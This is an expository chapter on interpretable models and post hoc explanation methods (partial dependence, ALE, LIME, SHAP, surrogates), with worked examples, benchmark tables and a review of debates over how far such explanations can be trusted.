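A language model does not get tired, so it might take over some of the reading. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-4o could understand a predictive model from a printed description, without running the model. They wrote 200 tests on invented data. In some, GPT-4o had to identify the most important feature or the model's prediction for a given case. In others, it had to work out what value of a feature would produce a given prediction.

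On 157 of the tests, GPT-4o answered 69% correctly for ordinary linear regression, 66% for a small tree-based model, and 17% for TabPFN, a tabular foundation model whose workings do not fit in a readable description. Singh and colleagues then had AI coding agents design new models that would both predict well and score highly on such tests. One of these, HingeEBM, scored 71% and was nearly as accurate as TabPFN. The agents saw only the other 43 tests while they worked, so they could not have the models print the answers to these 157. However, the agents optimized the models' descriptions for a language model, and people may not find them equally clear.

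The study doesn't show that language models can read models with very many features, because the tests that require a prediction use at most 20. GPT-4o made mistakes, such as failing to find the feature value that would give a certain output, even though the description contained the full equation. It dates from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

An AI agent that can run code could answer what-if questions about one case exactly by running either a readable model or a black box on altered inputs, so it gains little from the readable model there. The readable model helps more with questions about every possible case, such as whether the estimated risk ever falls as debt rises, because a program can check the whole curve for debt and the heat maps that include it, instead of a sample of cases.

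If a person reads only a language model's summary of 1,000 curves, the summary is itself an explanation and may not describe the curves accurately, though the person can check any statement in it against the relevant curve. Language models may make additive models with many features much easier to search, but people still have to make the final check of the important terms.

### Testing the rule about thousands of features

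Kishimoto and colleagues ran interpretable models and black boxes on six classification datasets with 561 to 5,000 features. If thousands of features made black boxes necessary, the black boxes should be clearly more accurate on these datasets. The table gives the share of correct answers. The additive models shown have either 50 curves and 50 pair terms or 500 of each.

| Dataset | Features | Logistic regression | Additive, 100 terms | Additive, 1,000 terms | XGBoost | Neural network |
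|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from phone sensors | 561 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.0% | **99.1%** | 98.5% |
| Spoken letters | 617 | 95.8% | 94.7% | 96.5% | 95.7% | **96.6%** |
| Photographs of clothing | 784 | 84.7% | 86.3% | 89.5% | 89.8% | **91.0%** |
| Epsilon (contest data) | 2,000 | **89.9%** | 87.7% | 89.3% | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| Guillermo (contest data) | 4,296 | 72.0% | 79.1% | 80.1% | **82.0%** | 77.4% |
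| Gisette (handwritten 4 or 9) | 5,000 | **97.9%** | 96.7% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 97.3% |

Logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network were each the most accurate model on two datasets. Logistic regression was the most accurate on two of the three datasets with thousands of features, including the one with the most features. On the third, it was 10 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to which model will be most accurate.

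Logistic regression may have done well on Gisette because the dataset has 5,000 features but only 5,600 training cases, and a shortage of data favours restricted models. It also did well on Epsilon, but the relation between features and outcome is probably close to linear there, since a dataset with 400,000 training cases isn't short of data. On Guillermo, even a single decision tree beat logistic regression by almost 4 points, which suggests that interactions or sharp thresholds matter.

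Results are similar on even wider data. Radenovic and colleagues tested how well models could classify news articles, represented by 146,016 features, into 20 topics. A linear model was right 82.4% of the time, their additive model without feature pairs 84.5%, a neural network 84.9%, and XGBoost 76.8%.

The table also shows that cutting the additive model from 1,000 terms to 100 lowered accuracy by between 1.0 and 3.2 percentage points on four of the six datasets, and by less than half a point on the phone data. On Gisette the shorter version scored higher, but the longer version's results varied widely between runs. A builder with hundreds of features may therefore have to choose between a model that someone can look through in an afternoon and one that is a few points more accurate.

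These comparisons included no tabular foundation models, which might have done better than XGBoost on some of the tables. Many of the features are also pixels, sound measurements or unnamed contest variables, so a person can list the weights of the logistic regression that did best on Gisette but can hardly interpret them.

### The order of the interactions

A much narrower dataset shows what can defeat a GA2M. CoverType asks for the type of forest on a plot of land, using 54 features. Radenovic and colleagues fitted models that allow increasingly complex terms:

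| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear | 72.5% |
| One curve per feature | 73.7% |
| Curves and pair terms | 89.1% |
| Terms for up to three features | 96.3% |
| XGBoost | 88.6% |
| Neural network | 96.9% |

Curves add little to the linear model, pairs add 15 percentage points, and triples close nearly all of the remaining gap to the neural network. With 54 features there are 1,431 possible pairs and 24,804 possible triples. Radenovic and colleagues don't consider the model with triples interpretable, because a person can't easily picture how three features act together. Someone who needs an interpretable model therefore loses about 8 percentage points on 54 features, but would lose less than half a point on 146,016 word counts.

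Radenovic and colleagues write that pair terms were enough to match or beat black boxes on six of their seven main datasets. This is a little generous, since XGBoost had a lower error on California house prices and the neural network did slightly better on the news articles. But both gaps were small compared with the one on CoverType.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model depends more on the order of the interactions than on the number of features. A builder can measure this loss by fitting a linear model, a GAM, a GA2M and a black box to the same data and seeing where the accuracy stops rising. A sparse linear model, which gives most features a weight of zero, is also worth including when there are few cases per feature. Among the regression methods that Billa and colleagues tested, the lasso, which fits a model of this kind, ranked higher on such data than on other data.

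Weld and Bansal's rule holds better for inputs such as raw images and sound, which they mention as the usual source of millions of features. In these inputs, a single feature means almost nothing by itself, and the useful patterns combine many features. Inputs with these two properties tend to have a very large number of features, which may be why the number looks decisive.

### Features that people understand

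Features can also be hard to understand when a table has only a few of them. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and one about predicting who smokes from medical measurements. The researchers then compared a model that used the five most useful features with a model that used the five features people understood best among the ten most useful.

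Using the understandable features had little effect on accuracy. For two kinds of tree-based model on each dataset, the change (averaged over the two classes) ranged from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 0.2. In the smoking data, for example, waist size and blood sugar replaced triglycerides and a liver enzyme. The ratings came from only 54 people, about 13 per feature, who were not necessarily the people who would use the models. Rossberg and colleagues also did not test whether the new explanations helped anyone.

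Some of the low ratings had little to do with the concept itself. In the smoking data, people found hearing in the left ear the hardest feature, probably because they did not know its scale. In the telephone data, the program had split the type of contract into separate yes-or-no features, so an explanation could show that a customer did not have a one-year contract without showing which contract they had. Builders can document each scale and show the parts of a split feature together, which fixes both problems without changing a model's predictions.

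## How post hoc explanations are computed

Most post hoc methods for tabular data are model-agnostic, meaning they only need to run the model on chosen inputs and record its outputs. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects describe how predictions change on average as one feature changes, LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction, and a global surrogate approximates the whole model.

Post hoc methods can give different answers about the same model. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained XGBoost to predict a target unrelated to all 20 features. SHAP showed that the predictions depended on some of the features, but shuffling a feature's values in new data did not make the predictions less accurate. Both results were correct, because the model used those features even though they did not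 help it predict the target.

A model with two features is small enough to check each method by hand:

f = x₁ + x₁ · x₂

Each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output is 2 at (1, 1), −2 at (−1, 1), and 0 whenever x₂ is −1. It has mean 0 and variance 2. x₁ alone and the product x₁x₂ each contribute 1 to the variance, so half of it depends on x₂. A GA2M would represent this model exactly, with a rising curve for x₁, a flat curve for x₂ and a heat map for the pair.

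### A curve for each feature

To compute the partial dependence of a risk model on age, the program sets everyone's age to 50, leaves their other features alone, runs the model on every row and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for other ages and plots the averages. For feature j at value v:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, the other features of case i)

In the two-feature model, the partial dependence of x₁ is a line from −1 to +1. For x₂ it is flat, because setting x₂ to 1 gives outputs of 2 and −2, which average 0, and setting it to −1 always gives 0. Someone who saw only the plot for x₂ would conclude that x₂ has no effect.

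*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposes drawing one curve per case instead of the average curve. As x₂ goes from −1 to 1, the curves for cases with x₁ = 1 rise from 0 to 2, and the others fall from 0 to −2. The spread shows that x₂ interacts with another feature, but not which one. A partial dependence plot of x₁ and x₂ together would show the interaction, but the user has to decide which pairs to plot. In a GA2M, the fitting program has already chosen the pairs, and the model contains no other interactions.

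Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model. Here the sum is x₁, which has an R² of 0.5 against the model's output, the highest that any set of single-feature curves could reach.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Setting everyone's age to 5 creates five-year-olds who weigh 90 kilograms, and the model's output for them may be arbitrary. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, fitted a decision tree to 200 cases in which two features were nearly equal and the target was x₁ + x₂². The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at small values because the average included cases with a small x₁ and a large x₂, a combination absent from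 the tree's training data.

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), uses only small changes to real cases. The program divides the feature's range into intervals. For the interval from 50 to 52, it takes only people of about that age, predicts each person's risk at 50 and at 52, and averages the differences. Adding up these averages from the lowest interval gives the curve:

ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (average of f(upper edge of interval k, rest) − f(lower edge of interval k, rest)) − constant

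The sum runs over the intervals up to v, and the constant makes the curve average zero. Because each person's other features are the same in both predictions, the separate effects of those features cancel. The ALE curves in Apley's example were close to the truth. In the two-feature model, however, the ALE curve for x₂ is as flat as the partial dependence curve, because raising x₂ increases the output by 2 in half the cases and decreases it by 2 in the other half.

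ALE also requires fewer predictions. It takes two per case for each feature, whereas partial dependence takes one per case for every point on the curve. For a table of 30,162 people, a 50-point curve takes about 1.5 million predictions with partial dependence and about 60,000 with ALE. Both methods return a GAM's own curves, up to a constant.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* and describe these steps:

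1. Describe the case by components that a person can understand, such as which words a message contains.
2. Create thousands of variants by removing random components.
3. Run the black box on every variant.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original case.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few components to the weighted results.

The weight of a variant at distance D is exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The linear model g minimizes:

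Σ (weight of variant z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The coefficients of g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers. Explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest using 5,000 variants took less than three seconds on a laptop.

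The user chooses the width of the neighbourhood, and the two-feature model shows how much this matters. Suppose LIME explains the output at (1, 1), using the four possible cases as its variants. If a case that differs in one feature has weight w, a case that differs in both has weight w². The fitted slopes are then:

| Weight of a case that differs in one feature | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
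| 1 (all four cases count equally) | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Each row is the best linear fit for its neighbourhood. With a wide neighbourhood, x₂ seems irrelevant, as it does in the partial dependence plot, but with a narrow one its slope is almost half that of x₁.

The user also chooses the components that LIME uses to express the explanation. They need not be the model's own features, but some sets of components cannot express what the model does. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of image regions could explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs retro.

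### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's profit among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) apply them to predictions under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). In SHAP, the profit is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, and the members are the features.

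Imagine learning the features of a case one at a time. At first the best guess is the average prediction. Each new feature moves the guess, and the last one brings it to the model's actual output. The size of each move depends on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average move over all possible orders. With M features and v(S) for the guess when only the features in set S are known:

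φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. At (1, 1), where the output is 2, the two-feature model gives:

| Order | Guess at each stage | Move due to x₁ | Move due to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0 |
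| **Shapley value (average)** | | **1.5** | **0.5** |

At (1, −1), where the output is 0, the same calculation gives 0.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. The value for x₁ falls from 1.5 to 0.5, although x₁ is 1 in both cases, because Shapley values split the product equally between the two features. A GA2M shows +1 from the x₁ curve in both cases and a pair term that changes from +1 to −1.

The split makes what-if questions harder. A reader who sees a value of 0.5 for x₂ at (1, 1) might expect a small change if x₂ flipped, but the output would fall by 2. The heat map of a GA2M shows the full change. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with SHAP interaction values, which separate each feature's own effect from its effects in pairs. At (1, 1) the values are 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1 for the pair, the same as in the GA2M. They still describe one case at a time,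 whereas a heat map covers every combination of values.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, only Shapley values have three properties together:

- **Local accuracy:** the values and the average prediction add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the case's simplified description gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its value does not fall.

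Computing the values exactly is expensive. The 23 features of the home-equity model form about 8.4 million sets, and each set needs its own v(S). Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of sets by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes it as a local linear fit with its own variants and weights. A set of k known features out of M gets the weight:

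(M − 1) / [ (number of sets of size k) × k × (M − k) ]

With four features, a set of one or three features gets a weight of 0.25, and a set of two gets 0.125. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match both the average prediction and the actual one. LIME's weights instead shrink with distance. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that this difference significantly changes how the two methods credit non-linear effects.

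Sampling remains slow when there are many cases and features. Lundberg and colleagues used 333 features to predict kidney failure. They estimated that explaining these predictions with good precision by sampling would take almost two days of processor time, and that computing the interaction values would take more than three years.

### TreeSHAP and the treatment of missing features

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues designed for decision trees and sums of trees, computes exact values much faster. To find v(S), it sends the case down each tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the case's branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training cases that took it.

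Doing this separately for every set of features would take time proportional to M × 2^M, where M is the number of features. TreeSHAP instead makes one pass through the tree and records what share of the sets of each size reaches each leaf, so its time grows with the square of the tree's depth D. With 30 features and trees six levels deep, M × 2^M is about 32 billion and D² is 36. A boosted model's values are the sums of its trees' values.

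This version is called path-dependent SHAP. Background SHAP instead fills in the unknown features with values from the rows of a user-supplied dataset and averages the resulting predictions. Conditional SHAP averages only over cases that resemble the one being explained in its known features, which avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values but requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the background and conditional versions generally agree only when the features are independent.

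Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the small model are now equal in 80% of cases, though each is still +1 half the time. The average output becomes 0.6, so the values at (1, 1) must add up to 1.4. Each approach divides this amount differently:

| Treatment of unknown features | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Background, using the training data | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Path-dependent, in a tree that splits on x₁ first | 1.5 | −0.1 |
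| Path-dependent, in a tree that splits on x₂ first | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The two trees give the same output for every case, yet path-dependent SHAP shows x₂ slightly lowering the prediction in one and contributing more than x₁ in the other. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge that equivalent trees can receive different explanations, but say path-dependent SHAP is still the most widely used version because it is fast. A similar choice arises when ranking features across a whole model. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that marginal and conditional importance measures often differ drastically when features are highly correlated.

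Speed is becoming a weaker reason to prefer the path-dependent version. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) computed background SHAP for 3 million rows, with 5 million background rows and 127 features, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. By their account, the best earlier method on any hardware took 44 minutes. Wettenstein and colleagues have also made the path-dependent version up to ten times faster, and XGBoost has adopted their code.

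The background data also determine what a score is compared with. With all applicants as the background, SHAP explains why a score differs from the average, and with only approved applicants, it explains why the score fell short of theirs. The main reason for the simulated credit refusal could therefore change while the model stayed the same, so Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report such choices along with the SHAP values.

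### Global surrogates and distillation

To train a global surrogate, the builder runs the black box on many cases and uses its outputs, not the real outcomes, as the training target. This is called distillation. The surrogate g minimizes:

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

The cases don't need known outcomes, so the builder can use as many as the black box can process. The surrogate's R² against the black box's output on new cases measures its fidelity. For the two-feature model with independent features, the best GAM surrogate has an R² of 0.5, while a GA2M surrogate can reach 1. Some builders use boosted trees as the surrogate and explain those with TreeSHAP, which is fast, but the explanation then approximates a surrogate that itself approximates the original model.

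Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) distilled a neural network into an EBM in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*. A wind farm operator sells power in advance, then pays or earns an "imbalance price" for any deviation from the schedule, and learns the final price only after each 15-minute period. The network had learned by trial and error in a simulator how far to deviate from the schedule each minute, based on five inputs such as the latest price estimate. Wind farm operators rarely use such networks because nobody can justify the networks' decisions to the grid operator.

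The researchers tested the controllers on six months of real data from the Belgian grid and an offshore wind farm, though not on the farm itself.

| Controller | R² against the network | Reduction in imbalance costs |
|---|---|---|
| Price rule common in industry | – | 54% |
| Decision tree with three levels | 0.45 | 77% |
| EBM with all 15 terms | 0.61 | 89% |
| EBM with seven terms based on expert input | 0.57 | 80% |
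| The same, trained with more weight on valuable decisions | 0.57 | 82% |
| Neural network | – | 93% |

An EBM with an R² of 0.57 would explain the network poorly, since it misses 43% of the variance in the network's decisions. Even LightGBM reached only 0.72. But Bruninx and colleagues intend the EBM to replace the network, so how well it controls the farm matters more than how closely it imitates the network. The EBM with all its terms kept most of the savings.

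The researchers could also inspect and change the EBM. One term continued any deviation that had already built up during the period. This made sense when the farm was deliberately holding back power, but not when the forecast was wrong, so they replaced the term with one that also depends on the forecast error. They were surprised that another curve cut output sharply when the estimated price was between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour. The network did the same, and the data supported this behavior because the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate was in that range.

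### Why edits do not carry back

If the wind farm had kept the network and used the EBM only to explain it, removing a term from the EBM would not have changed how the farm ran. Weld and Bansal doubt that any general method can translate an edit to a surrogate into a change to the black box, because building the surrogate discards information and generally cannot be reversed.

The two-feature model, whose best GAM surrogate is x₁, shows why. Suppose an expert decides that x₁ should have no effect and flattens its curve, so the surrogate becomes 0. The builder could try to make the same change to the black box by subtracting x₁ from its output, which leaves x₁ · x₂. The best GAM surrogate is now also 0, so the edit appears to have worked, but flipping x₁ still reverses the sign of every output. A model that always returns 0 has the same surrogate, so the builder cannot tell from the surrogate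 which of the two models they have.

A GA2M surrogate would reveal the product in this example, but it would miss an interaction among three features. Weld and Bansal expect researchers to find ways to transfer edits from the surrogate to the black box for particular kinds of model. Until then, a builder can change the training data and retrain the black box, or deploy the edited surrogate and accept its lower accuracy.

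## How far post hoc explanations can be trusted

A surrogate that omits an interaction can mislead people even if nobody tries to edit it. Rudin argues that every explanation simpler than its model has such gaps and must disagree with the model in some cases. An explanation that agreed in every possible case would be the same model in another form, and the builder could use it instead of the black box.

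Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's black box on 90% of applicants. Rudin worries that the surrogate is wrong about the other 10%, and that people can't trust any of its explanations without knowing which ones are wrong. The lender could find the mismatched applicants by running both models, but two models can give the same output for different reasons. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to imitate COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history. A linear model cannot reproduce a curved effect of age, so its race term may have captured part of that effect, because race and age are correlated in these data. Rudin would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

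The argument applies most directly to surrogates. SHAP values always add up to the model's exact output for a case, so they cannot differ from it in this sense. But this guarantees little because, as Selbæk and Hammer point out, invented values could add up to the same total. The doubt about SHAP is over how it divides the total among the features.

### The case for partial accounts

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that these explanations can be useful even though they only approximate the model. Human experts also give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. A doctor who can predict how a model's output would change with a patient's data can better decide how much weight to give that output, even if the doctor's understanding of the model is partly false.

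*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations to idealized scientific models, which can teach people about the world even though they are not strictly true. Its conditions are that an explanation should make testable predictions and that its users should know where it holds. SHAP and LIME don't meet the second condition by themselves. As Molnar and colleagues warn, model-agnostic methods can produce a plausible description without any sign that something is wrong.

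According to the same work, inherently interpretable models are simplifications too. They simplify the world, but a lender that uses a GA2M makes its decisions with the same curves that people read. A post hoc explanation adds a second simplification, of the model itself.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer measure how well explanations meet the demand for testable predictions. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. The explanation method gives a curve for each feature. For a new case, they read each curve's height at the case's value for that feature, then add up the heights and a constant. They fit nothing else, because a flexible second model could make up for a poor explanation.

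Partial dependence and ALE already produce curves. SHAP produces separate values for each case, so the researchers sort the cases into 20 bins by a feature's value and average the SHAP values in each bin. They do the same for LIME after multiplying each slope by the distance between the case's value and the feature's average.

They tested the four methods on 13 real datasets, with random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines as the black boxes. The table gives the R² of the rebuilt predictions against the black box's own predictions on new cases.

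| Method | Curves as they are | Curves with their heights shuffled | Curves rescaled to fit the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

As a control, shuffling keeps the heights of each curve but assigns them to the wrong feature values. Scores then fall below zero, which confirms that the test responds to what the curves show. Rescaling multiplies each curve by the number that fits best. It helps LIME most because LIME's regression shrinks its slopes, which makes its curves too flat, but they otherwise carry much of the right information.

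SHAP's lead depends on correlated features. It beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets but did slightly worse on all five artificial datasets, which had independent features. Partial dependence and ALE performed too similarly on the real datasets to rank, although Apley designed ALE for correlated features.

Even the best method missed a fifth of the variance in the black boxes' predictions, and the averages exclude a worse failure. Selbæk and Hammer dropped another dataset because partial dependence rebuilt a support vector machine's predictions far less accurately than a constant would have, and this one result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that dropping it removed the clearest real example of the failure they warn about on theoretical grounds.

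They also estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1–2% at the correlations typical of real tabular data. Their results suggest a larger loss. Rescaling should not improve R² when features are independent, but on the real datasets it raised the R² of partial dependence by about 15%. Noise in the curves may account for some of that increase.

### Two readings of the same gap

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of a model's partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of the model, so the summary misses exactly the model's interactions. By this measure, explaining a black box with these curves loses the same information as fitting an additive model instead, but the black box can still use the interactions to predict.

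The researchers then scored the rebuilt predictors on the original task, using the real outcomes in the classification datasets.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, on average | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

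Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's position, though they don't claim to settle the debate. The black box's AUC is 0.017 higher than the additive model's, and its SHAP curves show nearly as much about the task as the additive model does.

The same numbers also support Rudin's argument. Decisions come from the black box, not from the predictor rebuilt from SHAP, and the black box's extra accuracy comes largely from structure that the SHAP curves omit. If an applicant were refused because of an interaction between features, the curves would not show it. The additive spline model is slightly more accurate than the best summary of the black boxes, and its curves describe it completely. The choice therefore depends on whether a gain of 0.017 in AUC is worth more than a complete explanation.

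The choice may be less stark than the experiment makes it look. The spline model has no pair terms, and a GA2M, which includes them, might have recovered some of the missing accuracy while showing the interactions responsible. The researchers also explained probabilities instead of log-odds, because tree-based models often output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. A classifier that is additive in log-odds is not additive in probabilities, so the scale may account for part of what the curves missed.

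### Explanations of a model with a known answer

Usually nobody knows the correct explanation of a black box. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got around this by applying KernelSHAP and LIME to their EBM for heart attacks as if it were a black box. They could calculate the EBM's overall ranking of features exactly and compare the two methods' rankings with it.

Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of feature pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. KernelSHAP scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, so it ordered about 86% and then 94% of the pairs correctly, compared with half for a random ranking. LIME levelled off at about 0.626, or 81% of pairs, even with more samples.

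LIME's ten most important features had a Jaccard overlap (the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists) of 0.45 with the true ten. This corresponds to about six correct features out of ten, though Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe it as getting roughly half of them wrong. Their τ of 0.884 for TreeSHAP compares an explanation of XGBoost with the EBM's importances, so some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference between the two models.

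The test may somewhat understate the accuracy of both methods. The researchers coded categories as whole numbers for LIME, and a straight line through arbitrary codes for US states means little. SHAP splits the joint effect of two features between them, while an EBM lists pair terms separately, so the two rankings may differ partly by definition. But an overall ranking is easier to get right than the reasons for one person's estimate, because errors in individual explanations can cancel out.

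A builder with a real black box has to rely on scores that are supposed to measure the quality of an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer tested six of these, including their own, by deliberately damaging explanations and recording how often each score rated the original as better. Their own R², faithfulness correlation and max-sensitivity each did so at least 95% of the time on average. Infidelity rated the original as better than a shuffled version only 35% of the time. Complexity and sparseness were right only about a third of the time. Both give better ratings to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and random noise can make an explanation look more concentrated, so a builder who relied on them could choose a worse explanation.

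Software can also introduce errors. Selbæk and Hammer found that, for models that predict a quantity, the standard LIME package stores two copies of its coefficients with opposite signs. Reading the more obvious copy reverses the sign of every effect. They now check for this by explaining a model whose output is known to rise with one feature and confirming that LIME's coefficient is positive.

### When methods disagree

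*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. Practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey report that the median correlation in that study between the feature rankings of methods people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A lender whose explanation methods disagree could choose whichever explanation it found most convenient.

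Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is not error, because the methods compute different quantities. In the earlier model x₁ + x₁ · x₂, the partial dependence plot is flat for x₂ while SHAP gives x₂ a value of 0.5 at (1, 1), and both calculations are right. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking three things before concluding that two methods conflict:

1. Both methods explain the same output, using the same features.
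2. They treat unknown features in the same way and compare the case with the same baseline.
3. The difference remains when each method uses more samples.

*XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement between explanation methods as a warning. Its software displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME results together so that analysts can see where they diverge, which may happen where features interact or data are scarce. In a German credit dataset, the methods showed similar patterns for loan length, loan amount and the status of the applicant's checking account. Such agreement makes it less likely that a pattern comes from one method alone, but it does not prove that the model has learned something true.

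*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training neural networks so that different methods of explaining them agree more. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is weaker evidence that any of the explanations is right.

Explanations can also disagree because of the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP to compare models that make the same predictions, and finds that their attributions can still differ depending on the kind of model. Two lenders could therefore give a person the same decision but different reasons, even if both used SHAP correctly.

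*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and still decide which of the correlated features comes first. Suppose income and spending carry almost the same information, and one good model relies mainly on income while another, equally good, relies mainly on spending. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and spending first for the other, but a stable ranking has to give both models the same order. The proof takes four lines, and the researchers have checked it by computer.

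One solution is to report the two features as tied. The result also applies to a GA2M's rankings, since retraining can shift an effect between correlated features in the same way. Choosing an interpretable model does not solve this problem, but users can at least see how the deployed model divides the effect.

### Hiding a biased model

LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on artificial cases, some with combinations of features that no real applicant would have, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

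In 2020, Slack and other researchers showed that someone can hide a biased model behind LIME and SHAP explanations that look harmless, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) recounts. The model only has to behave differently on artificial cases. A dishonest lender's model could use race to decide about realistic applicants and ignore race whenever a combination of features looks unnatural. Since LIME and SHAP mostly test the model on unnatural cases, race would hardly appear in the explanation.

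Günther and colleagues note that later research found more ways to manipulate explanations, and that checking explanations after the fact is hard. Lenders can cheat with a readable model too, by publishing one model and using another. But an auditor with the published curves and an applicant's record could detect this by recomputing the decision and looking for a mismatch, which isn't possible with SHAP values alone.

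The same weakness can lead an honest lender to mislead people, because a model's outputs for unrealistic cases may be arbitrary. Molnar and colleagues add that analysts sometimes want extrapolation, for instance to learn how a model would respond to unusual inputs.

### What SHAP values leave undetermined

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one cannot safely infer from a positive SHAP value that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a value of zero that the feature doesn't matter. People often make these inferences. Researchers who studied eligibility rules for clinical trials, for example, took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment.

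Suppose, for example, that a credit score depends only on age, peaks at 40 and falls steadily on either side. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score. A 45-year-old with an above-average score gets a positive value for age, although being older would lower the score. An applicant with exactly the average score gets zero, however steeply the score changes with age at that point.

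The 45-year-old's SHAP value also depends on everyone else's scores, through the average. If the lender changed the model only for people over 70, the average would change and so would the 45-year-old's SHAP value, but the effect of being a year older or younger at 45 would stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this by showing that, if the class of models is flexible enough, any SHAP value for a feature can occur with any behaviour of the model near a case.

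It follows that nobody can reliably infer the behaviour from the value. For any rule that uses SHAP values to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling:

share correct when the model rises + share correct when it falls ≤ 1

Each share refers to the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem covers every method that meets two conditions. The method's values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's value must also depend only on that feature's curve. Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, meets both conditions too.

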